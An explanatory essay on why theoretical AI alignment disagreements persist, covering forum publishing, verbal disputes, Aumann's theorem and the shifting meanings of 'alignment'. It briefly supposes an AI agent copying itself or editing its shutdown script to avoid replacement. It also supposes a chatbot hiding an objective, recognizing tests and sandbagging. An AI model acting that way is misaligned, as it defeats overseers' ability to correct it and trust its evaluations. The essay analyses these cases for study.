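# Why disagreements in theoretical AI alignment persist: the part played by vocabulary, notation and forum debate

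## Where theoretical alignment research is done and how it is published

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced artificial intelligence do what people want. Most people working on it today run experiments on existing AI systems. A smaller group uses argument and mathematics to ask how a machine more capable than its designers would behave, and what the designers would have to get right beforehand. Members of this group have disagreed for about twenty years over the same foundational questions, such as whether a very capable system would seek power whatever its goal, and whether the mathematics of ideal decision-making describes any machine that engineers will build.

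Theoretical alignment researchers coined many of their own terms, wrote much of their reasoning in ordinary prose rather than formal notation, and argued on web forums more than in refereed journals. Critics, including several within the field, suspect that these habits slowed the field or led it in odd directions. But the researchers may also understand one another well enough and simply disagree.

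### What the theory is about

Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out its research programme. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" when it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they argue that testing alone cannot show that a system does so. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a search program to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

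Soares and Fallenstein want a theory first, and they use chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to solve the game in principle, by laying out every possible continuation as a tree and working back from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of theory that MIRI began, are looking for a similar account of reasoning and decision-making in general.

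An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Chess programs and people are both agents.

A goal is whatever an agent's actions aim to bring about. In practice, "the system's goal" may mean what the designers intended, what the training process rewarded, or what the system's behaviour promotes, and these can differ.

A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers also determine how much of one good thing the agent would give up for another.

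The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. In the standard theory, an ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route past a vase or a slow route around it. The fast route has a 90% chance of a quick delivery with the vase intact (utility 10) and a 10% chance of a broken vase (utility −50), so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The slow route always ends in a late delivery with no damage (utility 6), so the robot takes it. Now suppose the designers forgot about the vase and gave every quick delivery a utility of 10. The fast route then has an expected utility of 10, so the robot takes it and breaks a vase on one trip in ten. The robot calculates correctly in both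 cases, so the error is in the utilities the designers specified.

An agent that calculates expected utilities needs a range of ways the world might be. Existing mathematics supplies one for an agent that observes the world from outside. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a real machine is part of the world it models, and that nobody had said what the range should be in that case. They call this the problem of naturalized induction. It is typical of the field's work in that the question sounds precise, has a name few outsiders would know, and still needs a definition to make it fully precise.

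### The venues since 2000

The field developed outside universities. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, the SL4 mailing list opened in February 2000 and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI, followed in July. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was for discussing superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the central figure in both. A participant recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that Yudkowsky had been intent on building "Friendly AI" since about the start of the list, and that the phrase's meaning became clearer over time.

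In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. Yudkowsky's posts there provided the initial material for LessWrong, a community site started in February 2009. Some of its first users came from SL4, according to *History of Less Wrong*. The institute spent these years mostly explaining the problem to others. According to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that later supported it, the institute took the name MIRI and turned to technical research only in 2013.

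In March 2015 MIRI opened a site for the problems on its own agenda. Its announcement, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), describes the subject as how to make machines pursue the goals their developers "actually intended" rather than a proxy. LessWrong was meanwhile losing activity. *A brief history of LessWrong* records that some people had declared it dead before a team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017 and rebuilt it. The same team launched a test version of a research forum on 10 July 2018 (Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*) and the full version on 29 October. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) explained that it would replace MIRI's forum and absorb its archive.

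By then companies and universities had entered the field. OpenAI was founded in 2015. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which put safety worries in the language of machine learning, appeared in 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, started the same year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* treats both as landmarks. But until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who was interviewed for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

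At least for theory, the forums kept their place after the newcomers arrived. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where computer scientists post papers before or without peer review. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The raw counts overstate the forum's share of the research, since a post may be only a few paragraphs long. But in another 2022 survey, cited in *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research.

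Theory is now a small part of technical AI safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists ten outputs that year for agent foundations and six for the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and machines. It lists 57 for attempts to provoke bad behaviour in current models. The gap is wide, though the counts are rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

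### A forum post and a refereed paper

An editor sends a refereed paper to a few specialists, usually anonymous, who write down their objections. The author has to answer these or change the paper before the editor will accept it, and the accepted text then stays as it is. A forum post appears as soon as its author submits it. Readers vote on it and comment underneath, and the author may answer the comments, ignore them or edit the post.

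As Habryka described the Alignment Forum at its launch, every post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment, and forum members can promote the best LessWrong material to the forum. Each post has one score from all voters and another from forum members alone. Transformer reports that membership requires "significant trust" from existing members, and that a job in alignment is not enough to earn it. Unlike a journal, the forum screens contributors rather than individual papers, so members can post their weakest work as easily as their best. Votes come without reasons, so a high score may mean that readers checked the argument or that they liked the conclusion.

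Publishing on a forum is faster than publishing in a refereed venue. Seb Farquhar, an alignment researcher, noted in a forum comment that four months is a good turnaround for refereed venues, and that they have few reviewers who know the subject, so the reviews dwell on distractions. Forum readers can also catch errors that a hurried referee would miss. When the 2025 *Shallow review* appeared, a reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that it listed the company's work under titles that did not exist, and that the link to one supposed critique was a placeholder. The compilers had asked readers to report mistakes and promised to edit in the corrections, whereas a journal would have needed to publish a formal correction.

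Peer review is not fully reliable either. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) treats its usefulness and sustainability as open questions for science in general. The strain is worst in the field where alignment researchers would submit their work. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica Hullman, 2026) cites reports that the latest submission cycle of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, drew more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous one, which is too many for the available human reviewers.

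The forum's drawbacks are harder to see, because they consist largely of criticism that is never written or never made public. Farquhar guesses that criticism from people who think differently is unpleasant to receive and laborious to give, so a system that relies on goodwill will get too little of it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who compiled one of the forum's introductory series, was more pessimistic in a comment on Habryka's *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), which called for researchers to review the forum's older posts. Shah expected reviewers to repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether a piece of work was worth doing at all, and to skip the details, where a review would be useful. Shah did review papers in detail, but mostly in private messages to their authors, because a public version might take ten times the work. Some careful criticism is therefore unavailable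 to other readers. A new refereed journal for the field, *Alignment*, aims to put some of it on record.

Forum posts can be edited while people are arguing about them, which causes trouble of its own. Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a post, urged forum researchers to write proper papers. It remarked that not publishing builds a "moat" around one's research, and a footnote added that incentives may be subconscious drivers of behaviour. One commenter took this as an accusation about motives. Krueger denied it and inserted "or indirect" after "subconscious". The commenter replied that the old wording had plainly made the accusation and that the new wording was ambiguous. Two other commenters argued at some length over whether papers are worth the effort, until one of them pointed out that they had agreed all along.

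### The claim and its rivals

The complaint about the field's habits contains three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others.

One explanation for these disagreements is that researchers talk past each other because they coin their own terms or use ordinary words in private senses. Terminology does vary, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) notes the field's range of naming conventions and ways of dividing up the problem. But it mentions contested hypotheses in the same sentence, and people who use different terms may still understand each other.

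The argument for notation is that it makes terms precise. An argument in prose can use "goal" to mean what training rewarded in its premise and what the machine pursues in its conclusion, without readers noticing. A mathematical definition would expose the change in meaning. Shah complained that much alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. He recommended stating arguments more rigorously, but warned that "there are a lot of skulls along this road".

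The claim about forum debate is that even clear arguments don't lead to agreement when nobody has to answer objections and nobody records which ones have succeeded.

The three habits often occur together, but they don't have to. MIRI's 2014 agenda poses technical problems under names MIRI coined, a forum post can contain a complete proof, and a refereed philosophy paper may have no formulas. The habits also need different remedies, since a glossary would help with vocabulary but not with an author who ignores critics.

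Alternatively, the disagreement may be mostly real. People may start from different background beliefs. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned a review of MIRI's work in 2016, thought that MIRI put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents. It also found the institute's way of communicating idiosyncratic, so one observer saw signs of both explanations. Beliefs about method differ as well. Shah is sceptical of analogies as direct evidence and uses them to find hypotheses, which then need checking against the underlying mechanism. Someone who gives analogies more weight will draw different conclusions from the same clearly worded argument.

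Researchers may also agree on what a result shows but disagree on whether it matters. Shah thought that the technical claims in a piece of work are often uncontroversial, and that people disagree over whether it makes progress on alignment. If that is right, better definitions would not resolve most of the disagreement. But another participant in the same discussion had the impression that many researchers gave the more pessimistic school a 5 to 25 per cent chance of being largely right, yet did not engage with its arguments because they were too imprecise. In that case, imprecision would be doing a lot of harm. Both claims are impressions from people in the field, who gave no counts to support them.

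Another explanation is the lack of decisive experiments. Soares and Fallenstein accepted in 2014 that until practical smarter-than-human systems existed, nobody could show why such a system solves the abstract problem. Researchers now have far more capable systems, which they test for deception and scheming. But applying a result about a present model to a much more powerful successor requires an assumption about what the two have in common, and theorists can dispute that assumption as readily as the original claim.

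The last rival explanation is incentives, which could keep a dispute alive even if everyone in it used words the same way. One version is Krueger's moat, in which a researcher whose ideas exist only in scattered posts faces less competition, and newcomers have to come and ask. A commenter thought it more likely that people exaggerate the drawbacks of academic writing because they find it boring and frustrating. In companies, the pressure comes from above. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, which affected what people chose to work on.

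These explanations are hard to choose between because there has been only one field of theoretical alignment research. A clean test would compare two such fields with similar people, problems and funding, only one of which had a standard vocabulary and referees. Comparisons within the existing field are much weaker tests. Even if work on arXiv provokes fewer foundational disputes than work on the forum, the reason may be its subject matter, since Kirchner and colleagues found that the two venues carry different kinds of work, and applied questions are easier to settle wherever people publish them.

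Disagreement may have caused the lack of refereeing, instead of resulting from it. Habryka held back from building an official review process because the field had no settled framework, which made shared standards of quality hard to create. Differences in vocabulary could also result from disagreement, because schools that already disagree about what matters will each name the things they care about.

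Individual disputes are easier to examine than the field as a whole. If two researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will "have goals", someone can ask each of them to describe what they expect the machine to do without using the word "goals", and see whether they still disagree.

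## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Philosophers have worked out a careful version of this test. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. The dispute ends once the people arguing notice that the phrase has these two meanings.

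Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what a word means, and that disagreement fully explains why one accepts a sentence and the other rejects it. He thinks it would be too narrow to require that they mean different things by the word, because people often intend a word in its ordinary sense and are mistaken about what that sense is. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes. One person thinks every false statement is a lie and says Sue lied. Another says she didn't. Both intend the ordinary sense of "lie", and they agree about everything Sue did.

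A dispute can be partly verbal and still contain a real disagreement. Two people can also seem to agree because they accept the same sentence in different senses. Some arguments about words matter a great deal because the word has legal or moral force, as "torture" does. Otherwise, the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. Mistaking a real disagreement for a verbal one could therefore end discussion of a question that is still open.

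### Banning the word

In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly substantive, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was verbal, with one kind of exception. When "going round" is banned, the campers in the squirrel example can only list the man's positions, and they all give the same list.

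The new sentence has to be part of the original argument, and Chalmers offers a rough check for this. If the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, or that it is false, they should also come to agree about the old one. Such a sentence is close to what alignment researchers call a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger matter. Their "double crux" technique is a search for a crux that two people share. Chalmers excludes sentences that would settle the argument only by settling what the word means. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but that is still an argument about how to use "planet".

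Questions of the form "What is X?" are especially prone to verbal disputes, and Chalmers tests them by giving each proposed meaning its own name. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. The two people may agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable and that freedom₂ would be more so, in which case they differ only over a label. Or they may disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a substantive question. Chalmers argues that once they agree about everything else, asking which of the two is *really* freedom is only a question about usage, which linguists can study.

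Eliezer Yudkowsky had described much the same procedure three years earlier, in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means an experience of hearing, so they agree once neither can use the word "sound". If they disagree about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, they expect to see different things, and banning words won't resolve the disagreement. Yudkowsky also applied the test to agreement. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say they expected artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that their expectations might turn out to be quite different once they had to describe it without using the term.

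Yudkowsky's rules are stricter than Chalmers's. LessWrong's entry on the technique, *Rationalist Taboo*, also bans synonyms, and Yudkowsky warns against inventing a replacement word, which is what adding a subscript does. He advises people to describe outward observations and inner mechanisms instead. This advice suits predictions about machines better than moral disagreements, since two people can expect the same events but disagree about whether they would be good.

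This technique has therefore been available since 2008 on one of the forums where alignment researchers argue. That makes long-lived verbal disputes among them somewhat less likely, but researchers who know the technique may not use it. Yudkowsky admitted that it takes more effort than defining one's terms, and a 2012 post on the same site was titled "Work harder on tabooing 'Friendly AI'".

### A system that "has goals"

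Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep its servers online. Mara says the agent has goals, and Joel says it doesn't. A colleague asks them to describe what they expect the agent to do without using the words "goal", "want", "aim", "try" or "prefer".

The colleague starts with the agent's ordinary work and asks whether it will find another way to restart a server if its usual way fails. Both say yes, because they have seen it do so. The colleague then asks whether an engineer could find one component inside the network that represents "servers online" and controls all the agent's choices, and they both say no.

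If they keep agreeing like this, the dispute was verbal. Mara used "goal" to mean a pattern of behaviour in which the agent reaches the same result by different routes (goal₁), while Joel used it to mean an internal representation that controls behaviour (goal₂). They agree that the agent has goals₁ but not goals₂.

But the colleague also asks what the agent will do if the staff decide to replace it, a situation that never came up in its training. Will it copy itself to another machine, or edit the script that shuts it down? Mara thinks there is a 40% chance that it will do one of these, and Joel thinks 2%. They can now state their disagreement without any of the banned words.

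The colleague still has to check whether this is what Mara and Joel were arguing about. Would Joel say that the agent has goals if he came to expect the copying? Would Mara take back her claim if she stopped expecting it? If both say yes, they have found the real dispute. If Mara would say that the agent has goals whatever it did about being replaced, their original argument was about the word, and their disagreement about the copying is a separate and more important one.

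A better definition of "goal" won't reconcile the estimates of 40% and 2%. Mara may believe that training a system to reach one result usually makes it protect its ability to do so, while Joel may believe that training produces habits that stop working in unfamiliar situations. Even if they agreed on 2%, Mara might think the company should switch the agent off, and Joel might think the company should worry about something else.

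### Words that nobody can replace

The test would have gone differently if Joel had meant that the agent has no conscious desires. With "conscious" banned, he could talk about what the agent feels or experiences, but if those words were banned too, he couldn't state his view, even though he might still really disagree with Mara. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, because it involves a concept so basic that nobody can explain the disagreement in simpler terms. Moral disputes are another example, since two philosophers can agree on every nonmoral fact about an action and still disagree about whether a person ought to do it.

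Bedrock disputes are the exception to the method of elimination, and people can disagree about which disputes are bedrock. Daniel Dennett argued that once people have settled what a mind can do, further questions about its consciousness are empty. Chalmers thinks a real question remains, but he also thinks bedrock is rare. If two people agree on everything else about an object and disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about a word. Most technical terms in alignment look more like "car". Arguments about which outcomes would be good for people are more likely to reach bedrock.

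Two sides can also translate each other's claims and still disagree about facts. Presentists believe that only present things exist, and eternalists believe that past and future things exist too. Eternalists can read the presentists' "exists" as "exists now", and presentists can read the eternalists' "exists" as "existed, exists or will exist", so each side can restate everything the other says. Some philosophers have concluded from this that the dispute is verbal. Chalmers replies that this doesn't follow if both sides are using the same basic notion of existence, since they would then still disagree about what it applies to. A translation ends a dispute only if both sides accept that it captures what they meant.

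### Rival schools and partial translation

Elimination works only if the two sides share enough other words to state what remains. This may be in doubt when a field is split into schools, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn said the study of light was before Newton. No writer could take a common set of beliefs for granted, so each felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. The schools made discoveries that Newton later used, but Kuhn thought their work added up to something less than a science. Theoretical alignment research looks similar, with its competing agendas and terms that researchers coined themselves. But Kuhn was describing how the schools worked, and their members may have understood one another perfectly well.

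Kuhn made the stronger claim that theories on either side of a scientific revolution are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the word "planet" as one example. In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun is a planet and the earth isn't, and in Copernicus's it is the other way round. Redefining the word won't fix this, because its meaning depends on other terms and on the laws that connect them. "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary. If two schools of alignment research differed in this way, banning one word would achieve little, because its replacements would have the same problem.

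The usual reply is that partial translation is enough, and Kuhn's later work supports much of this. He came to think that translation fails in small groups of terms that are defined through one another. He thought that incommensurable theories could still be compared, and that people could learn both vocabularies, as they learn a second language. He had done so himself as a graduate student, when he found Aristotle's physics absurd until he realised that Aristotle's "motion" included growth and other kinds of change. Paul Feyerabend, who popularised the term "incommensurable" alongside Kuhn, argued that experiments could decide between such theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid, which supported the atomic theory of heat against its rival.

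If someone can state the positions of two schools in a way that each school's own members accept, and the schools still disagree, this suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

Kuhn also described disagreements that remain among people who are fluent in both vocabularies. Scientists value accuracy, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness, but can weigh these differently without being irrational. They can also disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it didn't explain why bodies attract one another. A critic could follow every derivation and still make that objection. Rohin Shah's impression was that many disagreements in alignment research are of this kind.

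### Why understanding each other may not be enough

A theorem in probability theory seems to show that people who understand each other should end up agreeing. A person's prior is the probability they give an event before seeing their own evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if each person has evidence the other has never seen.

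The proof starts with every situation that remains possible given what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. In all of these situations, Alice's private evidence leads her to the same posterior, p, because otherwise p would not be common knowledge. Her average over all the situations is therefore also p. Bob's average is q, by the same reasoning. Both are averaging over the same situations with the same prior weights, so p = q.

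*Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a forum post, gives Aumann's own example. Alice and Bob have a coin that may be biased, and they consider every degree of bias equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. Alice sees heads, so her probability that the next toss will be heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Bob sees tails, so his falls to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 1/2.

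People can take longer to reach agreement and still be wrong. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of work on the theorem, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) imagine two scientists considering seven possible laws of nature. The laws, labelled A to G, have prior weights of 4, 2, 8, 5, 7, 2 and 4 out of 32. A hypothesis holds under A, C, D and E, so both scientists initially give it a probability of 24/32, or 75%. The true law is F, so the hypothesis is false.

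1. Alice's experiment leaves D, E and F, and her probability is 12/14, or 86%. Bob's leaves C, E, F and G, and his is 15/21, or 71%.
2. They exchange numbers. Bob knows that Alice would have given 0% under G, so he rules out G and moves to 15/17, or 88%. Alice knows that Bob would have given 82% under D, so she rules out D and moves to 7/9, or 78%.
3. They exchange numbers again. Bob knows that Alice would by now be certain of the hypothesis under C, so he rules out C and also moves to 78%.

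They now agree, and both are more confident of a false hypothesis than they were at the start.

In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson draw on Aumann's result to write that honest disagreement is impossible according to "well-known theory". Alignment researchers have argued in public for twenty years and know one another's opinions well, so this might seem to imply that, if they are honest, they must be misunderstanding each other.

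But the theorem shows only that when people keep disagreeing, at least one of its conditions fails. Misunderstanding is one possible cause. If Joel misreads what Mara's 40% refers to, her opinion isn't common knowledge between them. Aaronson lists many other causes in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004). People may, for example, distort evidence in their own favour, argue for fun, or doubt one another's honesty.

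People in a dispute may also have different priors. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* borrows an example from a probability textbook, in which a man announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers had each thought it 90% likely that the drug was safe. One trusts the man and thinks there is a 1% chance that he would say this about a safe drug. Her probability that the drug is safe falls to (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1), or about 8%. The other thinks he is a troublemaker who would say it about a safe drug 99% of the time, and her probability stays at about 90%. Both viewers understood the announcement in the same way and started with the same opinion of the drug, but they now disagree about its safety because they had different opinions of the man.

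Doubts about each other's judgement have a similar effect. In another example from the post, two people observe a coin through instruments that are right 99% of the time, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational on the subject. They get opposite results. Each then raises their own probability of being wrong about the coin from 1% to 4.6%, and the other's probability of being irrational from 20% to about 93%.

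Even a shared prior may not be enough to guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), Lederman points out that Aumann's proof uses assumptions that Aumann's own summary leaves out. For instance, the two people must have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that each revises it in the standard way. If either assumption fails, people with the same prior can know each other's opinions and still disagree.

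Aaronson defends the theorem against another objection, that the conversation would take too long. He proved that the number of messages two ideal reasoners need depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know. In his view, this leaves differences in priors as the main explanation for disagreement, and he finds those differences hard to justify. He asks how much people should trust an opinion if they know that with different genes they would hold the opposite one. That is a good reason for people to take their opponents more seriously, but it is weaker evidence about why real people disagree, since they may have different priors whether or not they should.

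Aaronson also shows how little an ideal conversation resembles an ordinary one. In his example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. If both met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but few people who reply on a forum expect the other person to move that far.

### What each explanation predicts

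Banning the contested word is the easiest test and should come first, because people can't compare probabilities or priorities until they know they are talking about the same thing. Many disputes will have more than one cause, so one test may narrow a dispute and the next may still not resolve it.

| Source of the disagreement | Both sides replace the contested word | Both sides see the same new evidence | Both sides accept a proof |
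|---|---|---|---|
| Different uses of a word | It ends | It continues until someone notices the word | It ends if the proof's definitions separate the two senses |
| Vocabularies that translate only in part | It shrinks, and people fluent in both can say what is left | Each side may describe the evidence differently | It continues if the sides read the theorem's terms differently |
| Different priors | It survives as different probabilities for the same event | It may narrow or widen, depending on whom each side trusts | It ends about the theorem, but may continue about whether real systems meet the theorem's assumptions |
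| Different views of what is important | It survives as different priorities | It survives unless the evidence changes what is at stake | It survives, because one side thinks that the result matters and the other doesn't |
| A bedrock concept | Neither side can restate it, and neither gives way | It survives | It survives unless one side gives up a premise |

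## The many meanings of "alignment" and other borrowed words

"Alignment" is a natural word to test this way, because researchers have argued about its meaning for almost as long as they have used it.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues originally worked on "Friendly AI". According to one account on the forum, MIRI worried that the phrase suggested the problem was only about giving machines good values, so it worked with Stuart Russell to introduce a more neutral word, "alignment". But researchers used the new word differently. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called systems "aligned" if they reliably pursue beneficial goals. Russell's "value alignment problem" was about matching a machine's preferences to human ones. On a web page dated 2015, Yudkowsky defined AI alignment far more broadly, as the whole subject of building advanced machines so that running them "produces good outcomes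 in the real world". But in a 2016 talk he used the word for something close to Russell's problem, repairing a robot whose utility function differs from ours.

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, also began with a broad definition. *AI alignment topics*, his note about research funding, used "alignment" to mean building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". In April 2018 he proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By 2021, when he was interviewed on the podcast AXRP, he was calling this "intent alignment".

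If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, Christiano would still call the assistant aligned. It is trying to do what the employer wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Learning the employer's taste in fruit would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano admitted that this definition was extremely imprecise, since nobody had worked out what "trying" means for a machine, and "what the person wants" was even harder to define.

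### The argument over Christiano's definition

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, objected in the comments. He thought that MIRI had used the broad sense first, and that anyone who now called AI alignment the most urgent problem could easily be misunderstood. He also felt that using Christiano's narrow definition meant implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities. That definition left out helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, both of which Dai considered urgent.

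Christiano replied that he had adopted the word at the suggestion of MIRI's Rob Bensinger, and that nearly everything MIRI worked on fitted the narrow definition anyway. In a later thread he called the broad definition extremely bad, because most people who work on AI think their work helps it produce good outcomes, so nearly all of them could say they work on alignment. He accepted that Yudkowsky's broad usage was older than his own, and that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of someone's research. Bensinger still prefers a broad sense. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes him calling "AI alignment" a good term for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, though it "collides with" Russell's and Christiano's terms.

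Who first used the word "alignment" is only a question about usage, but the participants also had a substantive disagreement about priorities, which they stated without the word. Rohin Shah suggested dividing the problem into motivation (getting an AI to try to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). He thought motivation was the most urgent part. Dai found the division useful but thought that some urgent problems came under competence.

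Shah expected that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how it could tell which actions were high-impact without already knowing what people value. He also worried that a well-meaning AI could give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that they could no longer get sensible answers from their values, much as machine-learning systems fail on inputs unlike their training data.

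This is a disagreement about how AI systems and human values will behave, and defining the terms wouldn't settle it. Dai wrote that he and Christiano had discussed it before and hadn't come close to resolving it. They did waste some time on the ambiguous word, since both threads include long exchanges about who had meant what by it and when.

### From existential risk to instruction-following

The word's meaning changed again when language models became useful. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of text. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how people got it to translate English into French by giving it a list with the last answer missing: "strawberry" followed by "fraise", "orange" by "orange", then "apple". The model could already translate, but OpenAI had to train it further before it would follow a plain instruction. Researchers called this alignment,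 and many came to use the word for getting language models to do what people want. Christiano's definition, by contrast, covered only what a system is trying to do, so a system that tried and failed could still be aligned.

Some people on LessWrong rejected the new usage. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* expected general agreement, outside companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, that teaching GPT to follow instructions better was capability work. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* complains that "alignment" is slipping down the "semantic treadmill" and that a new word may soon be necessary. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* reports a conversation with a researcher who did "just" alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff". A 2021 thesis by the same writer had called "alignment" the more specific of the two terms for work on existential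 risk.

This ambiguity can mislead people about facts. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that when a company says its model is very aligned, it usually means that the model seems well behaved to the company's staff. A listener may think the company can check what the model would do if it had more power.

*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" is getting an AI to do what its maker or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" is choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. This resembles Chalmers's use of subscripts. People who adopt the new words can still disagree about which problem needs more work. According to the post, almost all technical alignment research is about aimability.

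### Three ideals that may compete

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the fullest analysis of the current meanings of "alignment". They point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so any definition has to answer what is being aligned and what properties it must have. They find three common pairs of answers, which they call alignment ideals.

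| Ideal | What people want to align | What they want to align it to | When a system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | Its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in at least one respect |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | A moral or social standard from outside the system | Its outputs create, continue or worsen undesirable trends in society |
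| Takeover avoidance | What a future, highly capable system optimizes for | Targets that don't involve taking over | It optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world |

A recommender system that maximizes clicks may do what its developers intended and also make its users more polarized. Such a system meets the standard of task reliability but not that of social judiciousness. Researchers who care about takeover avoidance may approve of neither the system nor these standards, because they are concerned with much more capable machines that could hide their aims until humans can no longer interfere. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to this group, in about 2016, and say that academics and companies adopted it later.

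They also argue that the ideals can conflict, and their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Suppose a developer reduces a chatbot's invented answers from 20 in 100 to 5. The chatbot is more reliable at its task, and it spreads less misinformation, so it has also improved by the standard of social judiciousness.

The change may be a risk by the standard of takeover avoidance. If the chatbot hides an objective from its developers, a more accurate picture of the world could help it recognize when they are testing it. It could then behave well during tests, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Someone worried about this might oppose the improvement unless the developer also added safeguards.

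The example depends on how the developer reduced the hallucinations. Giving the chatbot better knowledge of the world might also teach it about its own situation, but training it to say "I don't know" more often might not. The conflict is therefore possible, but Jha and colleagues don't show that it happens.

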